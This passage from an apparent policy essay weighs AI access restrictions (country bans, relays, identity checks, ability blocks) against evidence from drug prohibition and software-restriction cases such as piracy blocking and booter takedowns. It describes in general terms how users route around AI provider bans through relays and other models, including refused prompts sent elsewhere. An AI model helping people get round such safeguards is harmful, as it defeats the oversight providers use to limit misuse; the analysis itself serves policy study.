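The percentages are invented, but the relay result doesn't depend on how good the screening is. The same classifiers check the text whether it comes from a direct customer or an honest relay, so break-even would still be 56% if they prevented 95% of the harm instead of 40%. The result depends only on how effective bans are. The virologists' platform suggests that bans lose most of their effect against a small, persistent operator. They probably lose less against a large laboratory, because Anthropic has a better chance of recognising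 it when it returns.

With open-weight models, screening quality matters a great deal. If screening prevented 95% of the harm, a user on the monitored service would cause only 0.025 units. Break-even would be 2.5% for an equally capable open-weight model and 5% for one that was half as useful. A developer with excellent safeguards therefore has the most to lose by driving malicious users away, unless the models those users can download are far weaker than its own.

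A refused request can still lead to harm, which that calculation leaves out. The Takaichi campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, and the virologists' platform sent its refused prompts to another model. In the first example, screening prevents 40% of the harm. If half of that harm happens anyway through another model, this adds 0.2 units, so a user with access to the monitored service causes 0.5 units instead of 0.3. Break-even for an equally capable open-weight model then rises from 30% to 50%. Shutting this user out adds less harm because they were already taking some of their worst requests elsewhere.

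## What does drug prohibition teach, and where does the comparison fail?

Nobody has yet measured both how many people an AI restriction stops and how much harm the rest go on to do. Drug researchers have come closer, because hospitals, police forces and coroners keep records whether or not a drug is legal. Several of their studies measure what people turned to in the years after a ban or shortage began.

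### Alcohol: a steep fall that partly reversed

The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Official sales figures stopped when the legal trade did, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate consumption. They found that it fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years.

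An early evaluation would therefore have credited the ban with stopping 70% of drinking, and a later one with only 30–40%. Even the later figure may be generous, because Miron and Zwiebel found almost no change in consumption immediately after the ban ended. If the law had still been holding back a third of all drinking in 1933, repeal should have produced a jump. (The Depression may have hidden one, since many people had little to spend.)

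Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. One possible explanation is that prices rose very little because illegal sellers could evade taxes and regulations cheaply. Similarly, AI relays can undercut official prices because many of them don't pay those prices themselves.

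### OxyContin: fewer pills, as many deaths

In August 2010, the manufacturer of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, replaced it with a version that was harder to abuse. Patients could still get the drug, so the change was more like an AI company adding safeguards to a model it still sells than like a country ban.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared American states by how much people had misused OxyContin before the change. Heroin deaths rose most in the states with the most misuse, as we would expect if the new pill drove people to heroin. The researchers found less evidence that overall opioid deaths fell in these states relative to others.

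In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. The climb was steeper in places where people already had more access to heroin and opioids. They estimate that one more person died from heroin for every opioid death the reformulated pill prevented.

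That doesn't mean everyone who misused OxyContin switched to heroin. Suppose heroin was five times as deadly per user. Total deaths would stay the same if only 20% switched and the other 80% gave up opioids. This is the break-even calculation from earlier, with h_m/h_u at one fifth. A company that saw 80% of its problem users quit would probably call the restriction a success, even though total deaths hadn't fallen.

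Evans and colleagues conclude that the gains from such a change "are easily undone when readily available substitutes exist." An attacker who can download a capable model with weak safeguards has such a substitute. But if the best available download is much less capable than the restricted model, we can learn little from the OxyContin result, because heroin was at least as dangerous as the pills it replaced.

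### Methamphetamine: a success that lasted months

In mid-1995, the US government disrupted the supply of precursors, the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects in *The War on Drugs*.

| Outcome | Initial change | Back at or near its old level |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Within 18 months |
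| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Within 18 months |

Use among people under arrest fell by 55%, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The price recovered after four months, long before the purity did, so the price alone would have suggested that the crackdown's effects had ended while buyers were still getting a weaker drug. The same could happen with relays, where the price can stay steady while buyers get a cheaper model or a shorter-lived account.

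Dobkin and Nicosia think the crackdown worked because only a few suppliers sold the chemicals. In a passage Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, they warn that this success may be hard to repeat with cocaine or heroin, which have less centralised sources.

Later precursor bans reduced American methamphetamine production but not the supply of the drug. According to *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, production in the United States fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015, and Mexico became the main supplier. A count of American laboratories would have made the bans look successful, but between 2007 and 2015 the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 and average purity rose from 56% to 92%.

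### Shortages that saved lives

Some drug shortages have saved many lives. When heroin became scarce in Australia in the early 2000s, deaths from opioid overdoses fell by 60%, according to Petrova's *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (2026). The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* credits Australia's geography, which let police cut the supply far more than American police ever had. The 60% figure would include deaths among people who switched to other opioids, which makes it better evidence than a fall in heroin deaths alone, but it would miss deaths among people who switched to a stimulant such as cocaine.

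Fentanyl may be a larger example. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, peaked at 76,000 in 2023 and began to fall in the middle of that year. By the end of 2024, the annual rate was down by more than a third. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, argue that a sudden shortage explains much of the decline.

Vangelov and Reuter's *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?* uses several kinds of data to argue that there was. The average purity of the fentanyl powder that police seized fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 11% at the end of 2024, and the number of seizures fell by 37%. Users also complained of a shortage. On a Reddit forum about fentanyl, the word "drought" appeared in about one thread in 760 before July 2023 and one in 28 afterwards.

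The team also looked at Canada, where deaths began to fall at about the same time. Canadian traffickers mostly make fentanyl themselves, while Americans get it ready-made from Mexico. Producers in Canada and Mexico both use chemicals from China, so the researchers suspect that the Chinese government restricted those chemicals. Petrova links this to a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023, but the meeting can't have started the decline because deaths had already been falling for months. Little is known about what China did earlier that year, and Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026) calls the paper "a bit speculative".

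Other papers give China less credit. *Triangulating Friction Points in the Fentanyl Supply Chain* (Austin, Timbs and Potter, 2026) attributes a substantial part of the decline to operations against Mexican cartels, which would not easily explain the decline in Canada. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) cautions against any single cause and notes that death rates in 45 states had peaked before mid-2023. That is a serious problem for an explanation that starts in 2023, though the sharpest slowdown in every region came in 2024, when fentanyl was at its weakest.

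In *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, Midgette and Reuter (2026) doubt that either of two policies meant to reduce demand or the risk of death had a substantial effect. They think changes in supply may have played a role in the decline. Reuter also co-wrote the supply-shock paper, so this isn't independent support for it.

Whatever caused it, the decline has lasted. By April 2026, annual deaths from all drugs were 40.5% below their peak, according to Dasgupta. Driscoll (2026), in *Study*, reports that experts expected the decline to end sooner because producers usually adapt quickly to controls on chemicals.

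There are signs that some have now adapted. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) used urine tests from people in addiction treatment. In the western United States, fentanyl concentrations fell by 59.3% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268.4% over the next two years, to about 50% above their starting level. Concentrations fell in the other three regions. The West had also moved from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger, so the rise there may reflect the change of product as much as a recovery in supply. Nationally, overdose deaths were still falling by 12% a year in the latest estimates, but *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) counted 430 counties where they rose.

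### Do bans favour stronger products?

The "iron law of prohibition" is the idea that banning a drug pushes the market towards more potent forms. Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* explains why. The largest cost of selling an illegal product is avoiding detection, and a crate of whiskey is easier to hide than the same amount of alcohol in beer. Under Prohibition, the price of beer rose by more than 700% and that of spirits by 270%. Spirits therefore became less than half as expensive relative to beer, and Americans drank more of them than before the ban. (Price rises this large are hard to square with Miron's suggestion that Prohibition barely raised prices.)

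Estonia seems to fit the pattern of a crackdown on one drug bringing in stronger ones. *Estonia beat fentanyl, then lost to stronger drugs* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the country's overdose deaths had fallen by more than 70% by 2018, after 15 years of raids and new laws against fentanyl, but that stronger synthetic opioids then took fentanyl's place. One of them, cyclorphine, is up to ten times as strong as fentanyl. But it has also spread in the United States, which never beat fentanyl. *Drug 10 times stronger than fentanyl claiming lives in the US* (McRae, 2026) reports that officials there have tied it to more than 40 deaths in two years. *Beyond Nitazenes* (Moens, 2026) puts deaths from the newest synthetic opioids in the hundreds across the United States and Europe. So Estonia might have got these drugs even if its police had left fentanyl alone.

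Shortages can also make drugs weaker. Methamphetamine sellers diluted their product in 1995, and fentanyl sellers apparently did the same in 2023. Sellers have reason to concentrate a drug when their main problem is hiding it, but to dilute it when they can't get enough ingredients.

The reason behind the iron law doesn't apply to AI, because requests to strong and weak models are equally easy to hide. But a fixed cost of evasion could still push users toward stronger models. Suppose a job costs $1 on a small model and $5 on the best one. If getting round a ban added $4 to either, the prices would be $5 and $9, so the best model would cost less than twice as much instead of five times as much. However, relays usually sell usage at a percentage discount. With 80% off, the job would cost 20 cents or $1, and the best model would still cost five times as much.

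The models that relays deliver don't fit the iron law well either. When Zhang and colleagues ordered an American model and received a different one, the substitute was sometimes stronger and sometimes weaker. Payments to relays surge after new American models come out, which could mean that relay customers particularly want the strongest models, but official customers are presumably keen to try new models too. Anthropic could test this by comparing how often programmers use Opus, its larger model, through relays and through direct accounts. If relay customers used it much more for similar work, the iron law would have some support.

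An open-weight model is usually less capable than the restricted one and may refuse less. That makes it more like street heroin than whiskey, because the user gives up a product with some built-in protection for one with none.

### Where relays resemble drug markets

Some people keep trying to get drugs or AI models after access is restricted. Addiction explains much of this persistence with drugs, but programmers don't go through withdrawal when they lose access to Claude. Extrapolating from drug studies would therefore probably overestimate how many ordinary AI users would turn to a relay. The studies may be a better guide to the behavior of spies and rival laboratories, who are paid to keep trying.

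Middlemen recover quickly in both markets. In October 2013, the FBI closed Silk Road, a drug market on the darknet, where sites hide the locations of their servers and users. A successor opened within about five weeks. Relays can replace a lost account even faster, and their customers may not have to change websites.

In 2017, police used this kind of displacement to move darknet customers into a channel they could monitor better. Dutch police had secretly taken control of a darknet market called Hansa before American authorities closed its larger rival, AlphaBay. Europol said that new registrations at Hansa rose eightfold as AlphaBay's customers looked for somewhere else to trade. The police watched them for about two weeks before closing Hansa too. An AI company acting alone would struggle to copy this because it has no power to seize a relay, but it could leave a known relay's accounts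 open for a while and study the traffic.

Buyers in illegal drug markets often don't know what they are getting. In the Estonian town of Kohtla-Järve, 112 people who inject drugs gave researchers urine samples and told them what they had taken. About a third said they had used fentanyl, a nitazene (another type of synthetic opioid) or a street drug called "strong". Half of that group's samples contained the opioid cyclorphine, according to Daily Baltic's *Study finds drug users may not know which opioid they take* (2026). WHYY's *Overdose deaths are falling, but Philly's changing drug supply makes quitting harder* (2026) reports that sellers in Philadelphia have mixed opioids with medetomidine, a sedative that makes withdrawal harder to treat.

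Relays mislead their customers, as drug dealers do, but the consequences differ. Adulteration is one of the worst effects of a drug ban because the wrong dose can kill the buyer. When a relay substitutes a weaker model, it mostly harms honest customers, such as a researcher whose results come from the wrong model.

Both kinds of restriction also leave the authorities with less information. An OxyContin pill contains a known dose and usually starts with a prescription, while heroin has neither. In this respect, a downloaded model is closer to heroin than an honest relay is.

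### Copies, suppliers and harmless users

Drugs get used up, so if police stop nine of every ten shipments, users have about a tenth of the usual supply until more arrives. But if Anthropic stopped nine of ten laboratories from distilling Claude and the tenth published its model's weights, everyone could use that model, including the other nine laboratories. There can't be a shortage of a published model like the drug shortage in Australia.

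Relays could face a similar disruption because they need a steady supply of new accounts. The methamphetamine case suggests looking for the part of that supply with the fewest sellers, which might be phone numbers, payment cards or verified identities. Nobody has published a count of these sellers, so we don't know whether such a bottleneck exists. Even if a provider found one, the relays might find a substitute within a few months.

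The supply of frontier models is more concentrated than the supply of drugs has ever been. One company usually has a new ability first and can withhold it from everyone, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Dobkin and Nicosia's reasoning therefore suggests that restrictions on the newest models could work. But the company loses this control once another developer publishes an equivalent, which took four to five months for Mythos Preview. Unlike a drug, a copied model goes out of date, so the company can restrict access again with each new release.

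Another country's government can also make a large difference. China banned fentanyl production in 2018, which Dasgupta says gave Mexican producers an opening. If the later restrictions on chemicals explain the shortage, they worked better because those producers still depended on China for ingredients. Many relays are also in China, but its commerce ministry has called American companies' country bans unfair and has little reason to help enforce them. China might still close relays for its own reasons, since unregistered AI services are illegal there.

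The most important difference is what governments want to prevent. Drug users themselves suffer much of the harm from drugs, so a large fall in use usually counts as progress. Most people excluded from Claude want to do ordinary work, but a few could do great harm to others. If a country ban cut Chinese use of Claude to 30% of its earlier level, as Prohibition first did with drinking, many people would lose a useful tool, and the ban might still not stop a single dangerous user.

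Alpert told the American Economic Association that disrupting the supply of a single drug may not be enough, and that treating addiction could work better. Most relay customers' demand isn't harmful, so it doesn't need treatment. A provider could win many of these customers back by selling them what they want, although the political reasons for the country ban would remain.

Studies of drug bans are informative largely because coroners count deaths from every drug. If they had recorded only OxyContin deaths, the new version of the pill would have looked like a success. AI companies count misuse of their own models, which is like counting only OxyContin deaths. Insurers and the firms that investigate hacks could count attacks regardless of which model the attacker used. They would need to keep counting for well over a year, since the methamphetamine crackdown still looked effective after six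 months.

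## What do past attempts to restrict software teach?

Software resembles AI models more closely than drugs do, because anyone who has a copy can make more at almost no cost. Governments, film studios, game publishers and police forces have tried to limit who can use a program or an online service. Researchers have measured how long several of these restrictions worked and where the people affected went.

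### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. The Commerce Department then took over licensing and kept most of the limits. Officials wanted intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign messages. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export products with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possible keys. Americans could buy products with 128-bit keys, which allow far too many for anyone to guess the right one.

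In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Customs officials investigated him for three years, but prosecutors never charged him. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so in 1997 PGP's supporters published the code of a new version in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them there. Foreign programmers could also write their own products, because the mathematics was public. In 1999, a George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

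The controls probably had more effect on people who weren't looking for encryption. Most foreigners used whatever came with their web browser, and the international version of Netscape's browser used 40-bit keys. In 1995, a French student cracked a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days on borrowed computers. So the rules may well have kept a lot of ordinary traffic readable, while anyone with something to hide could download PGP. An AI company would want its restrictions to stop people who are set on misusing a model and have little effect on ordinary users.

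The weakened "export grade" products also caused harm long after the rules had changed. Many websites kept accepting export-grade keys so that old browsers would still work. In 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK that exploited this. Someone who could intercept a connection tricked the browser and the website into using one of these weak keys, then cracked it with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of secure websites still accepted such keys, including American sites that the rules were never meant to weaken.

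By the late 1990s, American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and online shopping needed strong encryption everywhere. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the controls on publishing encryption code violated free speech. In January 2000, the government let companies export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review.

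A hosted model differs from PGP because the customer never receives a copy. Zimmermann couldn't have taken PGP back from anyone, but Anthropic can cut off a user's access to Claude in seconds. It keeps that power only until someone trains a good enough copy on Claude's outputs or steals its weights. A published model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 is like PGP, because its developer can't take back the copies people already have. Hosting also makes weakened versions less risky. Fable 5 is a little like an export-grade product, since Anthropic sells it to the public with some abilities blocked. But Anthropic can fix a mistake in Fable's safeguards on its own computers, rather than waiting 15 years for other people to update theirs.

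### Blocking pirate sites

British courts have ordered internet providers to block film piracy websites. The sites stay online, and users can get round the blocks with a VPN or find another site. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three rounds of blocking by providers with about 98% of the market. They used browsing records to compare heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them, because if a block changed behaviour, it should have changed the heavy users' behaviour the most.

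| Sites blocked | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid legal streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay alone, May 2012 | Rose | Rose | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, November 2013 | Fell for file-hosting sites, but not for torrent sites | Rose | 8% higher |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Fell | No significant change | 7–12% higher |

Blocking one piracy site, even the most popular, mostly sent people to other piracy sites. Blocking many at once moved some people to legal services such as Netflix. Danaher and colleagues think the larger blocks worked because they made piracy more trouble. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses several has to find a new one, learn to use it and risk malware. The 2013 results support this explanation. Many of the blocked sites were lists of links to films on file-hosting sites, and visits to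 those hosts fell. Torrent sites, which didn't depend on the lists, lost no visitors. If people had become afraid of the law, visits to torrent sites should have fallen too.

The changes were small in absolute terms. An affected user made about 2.4 visits a month to paid streaming sites after the 2014 block, so an increase of 7–12% amounts to one extra visit every four to six months. Affected users without a subscription became 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to start using a paid site.

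In *Website Blocking Revisited*, Smith summarises an earlier version of the study, which estimated that total piracy fell by 22% among affected users. The published paper makes no claim about how much visits to unblocked pirate sites fell, because heavy users' visits to those sites were already falling before the block. It also follows people for only three months, which may be too short for them to find and trust new sites. The film industry's trade association gives money to the research centre behind the study. Danaher told TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that the centre guarantees the right to publish regardless of what the studios say. The finding that the Pirate Bay block failed is unlikely to have pleased the studios.

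Netflix had entered the British market only four months before the Pirate Bay block in 2012. By late 2014 it was well known, so people who lost their usual pirate site had an easier legal option. With only three rounds of blocking to compare, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from blocking more sites and how much from Netflix.

Removing pirated films seems to work better than removing links to them. When American authorities shut down Megaupload, which held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, sales of big films rose. When German police closed a popular site that only listed links, new link sites replaced it. Relays are like link sites because each one leads customers to a model that someone else runs. Anthropic controls the model, but it can't shut it off without also cutting off its paying customers, as it had to do with Fable in June.

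### Copy protection for games

Game publishers use the program Denuvo to stop people from running unpaid copies. Skilled programmers, known as crackers, usually defeat it eventually, so it only delays piracy. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated what that delay was worth. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he studied 86 protected games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

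Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a game lost about 20% of its revenue if crackers broke its copy protection in the first week, and about 5% if the protection lasted six weeks. After twelve weeks, a crack made almost no difference, because most people who would ever buy the game had already bought it. heise online's *Games* quotes Volckmann's conclusion that publishers could then remove the protection "with minimal losses".

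Steam doesn't publish sales, so Volckmann estimated them from user reviews and player counts. Crackers may also put more effort into popular games, which would make it harder to separate the effect of a crack from the game's normal sales pattern. But the loss shrinks steadily with the age of the game, as we would expect if piracy were the cause.

The time it takes to crack Denuvo has varied widely. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* says crackers needed about a month to beat the first version in 2014. An upgraded version held for about a year and a half, but by 2017 pirated copies were again appearing on release day. From 2020 to 2025, progress slowed, apparently because only two crackers were still working on Denuvo. A protection measure that few people can defeat may hold for years and then fail quickly when someone new takes an interest. The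 same could be true of an AI company's defences against distillation, since few laboratories have the skill and money to train a strong copy.

### Cracked copies of a hacking tool

Cobalt Strike is a program that security testers use to imitate an attack on their own company's network. Criminals have long used cracked copies for real attacks, including ransomware. In April 2023, Microsoft, a health industry security group and Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, began a legal and technical campaign against these copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes the campaign as larger and more complex than the company's earlier operations. The partners closed more than 200 malicious domains, according to ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*. Two years later, the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80%, according to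 The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

This looks like a rare success against software that criminals had already copied. It was possible because an attacker using Cobalt Strike has to run a server that controls the infected computers. Investigators can find such servers by scanning the internet and ask hosting companies to take them down. But a criminal who runs a downloaded language model on a private machine doesn't need a server that anyone else can see.

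However, the 80% is Fortra's own figure, and it counts only copies of Cobalt Strike. Some attackers were already using Sliver, a free, open-source alternative, before the campaign began. If a gang switched from Cobalt Strike to Sliver and kept attacking hospitals, the count would still fall. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many gangs switched, so the campaign's effect on crime remains unknown.

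### Attack-for-hire sites

Researchers did measure the harm itself for attack-for-hire sites, also called booters. A customer can pay $10 or $20 a month to have a booter flood a website or a rival gamer's home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used decoy computers that attackers tried to bounce traffic off, and so could count attacks regardless of which site had sold them. It then compared each week's count with the number predicted from the long-term trend and the season. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to later police operations and added three more sources of attack data.

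| Action | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize one large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

Police timed two of these operations for December, when attacks sometimes fall anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat the 2022 figures as an upper limit. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp et al., 2019) used traffic data from internet providers to study the 2018 operation and also found only a temporary fall. One of the seized booters soon returned at a new address.

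The December 2022 operation took down 48 booters, about half of those then working. Of these, 25 came back, typically within a day, but the revived sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. Yet the total number of attacks was back to normal by February, probably because customers had found new booters or other methods. Someone who tracked only the revived sites would have missed this recovery and judged the operation a lasting success. An AI company might make the same mistake if it watched only the relays it already knew about. In May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned. The two biggest booters, which together reported more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds.

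These results seem to contradict the site-blocking study, since closing many booters together didn't work for long. The difference may be that people who lose a pirate site have legal alternatives such as Netflix, while a teenager who wants to knock an opponent offline has none. Some booter customers do give up. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of PayPal customers at one large booter switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Still, the booter probably stayed profitable.

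Many booter customers are young, and some believe the service is legal. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were a crime. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for those six months while attacks on American targets kept rising. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but Vu and colleagues report that the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

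Booters also resell each other's capacity, much as relays buy from larger pools. After the December 2022 seizures, ten suppliers received 97% of the automated orders still arriving at the seized sites. When police closed one large booter in 2018, several smaller ones seem to have failed because they relied on it. If the relay market is similar, closing a few wholesale pools could disrupt many retailers at once, though perhaps only for a few weeks.

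### Forums that moved elsewhere

A ban can also change the people who stay. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that Reddit had shut out: The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and Incels, a forum for men who blame women and their own looks for their lack of a partner. Each community's leaders set up an independent website and urged members to move there. The researchers collected more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

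Both communities shrank. Daily posts fell by 55% for The_Donald and 73% for Incels, and both attracted fewer newcomers. The members who remained posted more often than the average member had on Reddit, mostly because the ban had filtered out casual members rather than spurred the others to post more. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found almost 9,000 people who used the same name on both sites. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and typically posted less after they moved.

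The language did get worse in The_Donald. Among its posts about favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the share that software rated as highly toxic rose by 42%, from about 2% to 3%. People who had posted on both sites also became more toxic, so the departure of milder members doesn't fully explain the rise. The language in Incels did not change significantly.

If toxic posts are the harm in the break-even formula and the 42% rise applied to everything on the site, the new forum would produce 0.45 × 1.42, or about 64%, as many toxic posts as the old one. The ban would then have cut toxic posts by about a third, even though the surviving group was more extreme. This estimate leaves out members who went to other sites. A group's danger may also depend more on a few violent members than on its number of toxic posts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the link between toxic posts and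 real-world harm is unclear.

A forum becomes less useful to its members as others leave, which gives those who remain a reason to leave too. A relay's model works equally well however many customers it has, so we should expect AI users to be more likely to stay with their new channel than forum members were. But identity checks could filter out casual users in the same way, leaving a higher proportion of dangerous people on the relays.

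### Which of these conditions do frontier models meet?

In these cases, restrictions worked best when they closed many outlets at once, when people had a good legal alternative, or when most of what they protected was valuable only for a short time. Frontier models only partly meet each condition.

Anthropic can close a thousand accounts on the same day, but suppliers keep others ready, and the relays are spread over so many hosting companies that they are hard to close all at once. Closing every source at once is more realistic for a new ability, because at first only one or two companies have it. Fable's safeguards worked like a block on The Pirate Bay alone, since Zhipu moved to another American company's model.

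Ordinary programmers in China have a good legal alternative, since DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are cheap and close to the frontier. The relays lose a customer whenever a programmer chooses one of these models. The parallel with Netflix ends there, because film studios wanted pirates to go to Netflix and could count them there. Anthropic can't monitor someone who moves to Qwen, and the move also helps a rival. The trade is still a good one if the programmer was harmless. Someone planning a cyberattack is more like a booter customer, who has no legal substitute, and a laboratory that wants Claude's answers as training data is in much the same position.

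In one sense, the value of restricting a frontier model comes early. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of any downloadable model for only four to five months, so a company that restricted each new model for its first few months would cover most of the time when the restriction could matter. But while a game publisher can stop worrying after twelve weeks because it has made its sales by then, a hospital that hasn't fixed its software by the time an equivalent open model appears is still exposed.

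## Which restrictions reroute least?

A company can restrict who uses its model, what they can do with it, or how much a rival can learn from its answers. These restrictions differ in how many people they push elsewhere and in what the company can still see afterwards. No company has published a diversion ratio for any of them, so the second column of this table gives rough judgements based on the known cases.

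| Restriction | Likely rerouting | What the provider still sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country ban | High among people who badly want the model | Text from honest relays, but rarely who sent it | Studies of users in 2023, counts of relays |
| Identity check triggered by risk | Low among ordinary users, unknown among malicious ones | Everything from people who pass | No published pass rates |
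| Block on a dangerous ability | Low for users, high for the blocked requests | The user's other requests | A few cases, including Zhipu's |
| Approved users only | Low until an equivalent model appears | Text and a verified identity | No reported distillation of Mythos |
| Action against an organisation | High if it only loses accounts | Depends on recognising it again | Alibaba's second pool of accounts |
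| Shared warnings between companies | Lower than when each acts alone | More than any one company sees | A few cases, no measured effect |
| Worse answers for suspected copiers | Low until they notice | Everything, while they stay | Argument only for secret changes, company tests for hidden reasoning |

### Blocking people and blocking requests

A country ban probably reroutes the most people, because it shuts out a whole population to keep out a few. More than half of the Chinese scientists who wanted ChatGPT in 2023 seem to have got around the restrictions. Bans also fail to keep out some of the institutions they target. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. The search couldn't count institutions that had given up on Claude.

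Requiring ID only from suspicious accounts affects far fewer people than requiring it from everyone. Suppose 20,000 of a company's 1 million accounts belong to relays, and its warning signs flag 80% of those and 1% of honest accounts. Then 16,000 relay accounts and 9,800 honest ones have to show ID. If a tenth of the honest users refuse or fail, the company loses 980 of them. If it checked everyone, it would lose 98,000 honest users and reach only 4,000 more relay accounts, some of which would pass with a bought identity. Anthropic hasn't said how many people it asks for ID or how many pass, so outsiders can't redo this calculation with real numbers.

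Blocking only a dangerous ability gives most users no reason to leave. Anthropic says anyone can use Claude to review code, patch known flaws or look for vulnerabilities in their own software, but its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or a test of whether an attack works. Someone who needs both kinds of work can keep their Claude account and take the blocked requests elsewhere. Zhipu did something similar when it gave up on Fable. The bird flu researcher instead moved to weaker Claude models that Anthropic could still monitor.

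This design works only where a classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic found people using Claude to research new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons, and it couldn't tell from the requests which they wanted. It concludes that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users.

A company can also sell the results of a model's work without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans code the customer owns. The customer gets a description of each flaw and a suggested fix, but can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic argues that most of the risk comes from direct access. That seems right, but a list of unfixed flaws would also help an attacker, so the service's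 safety depends heavily on ensuring that customers scan only their own code.

### Programmes for verified users

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity automatically, and OpenAI's ordinary models then block less of their security work. Those who provide more evidence can apply for specially trained models. The first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, could search a compiled program for malware without its source code, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

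Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that by November OpenAI offered two levels of access through a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as investigating incidents, and Daybreak Red also covers simulated attacks. A small group of Red customers got the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, first. Google has a similar programme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber safeguards.

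Anthropic has published the most detail about who qualifies. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels.

| Level | Who can apply | What it adds | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
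| Specialized Access | Organisations | Tests of systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access show photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants need proof of their testing work, such as professional accreditation, and must run background checks. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government.

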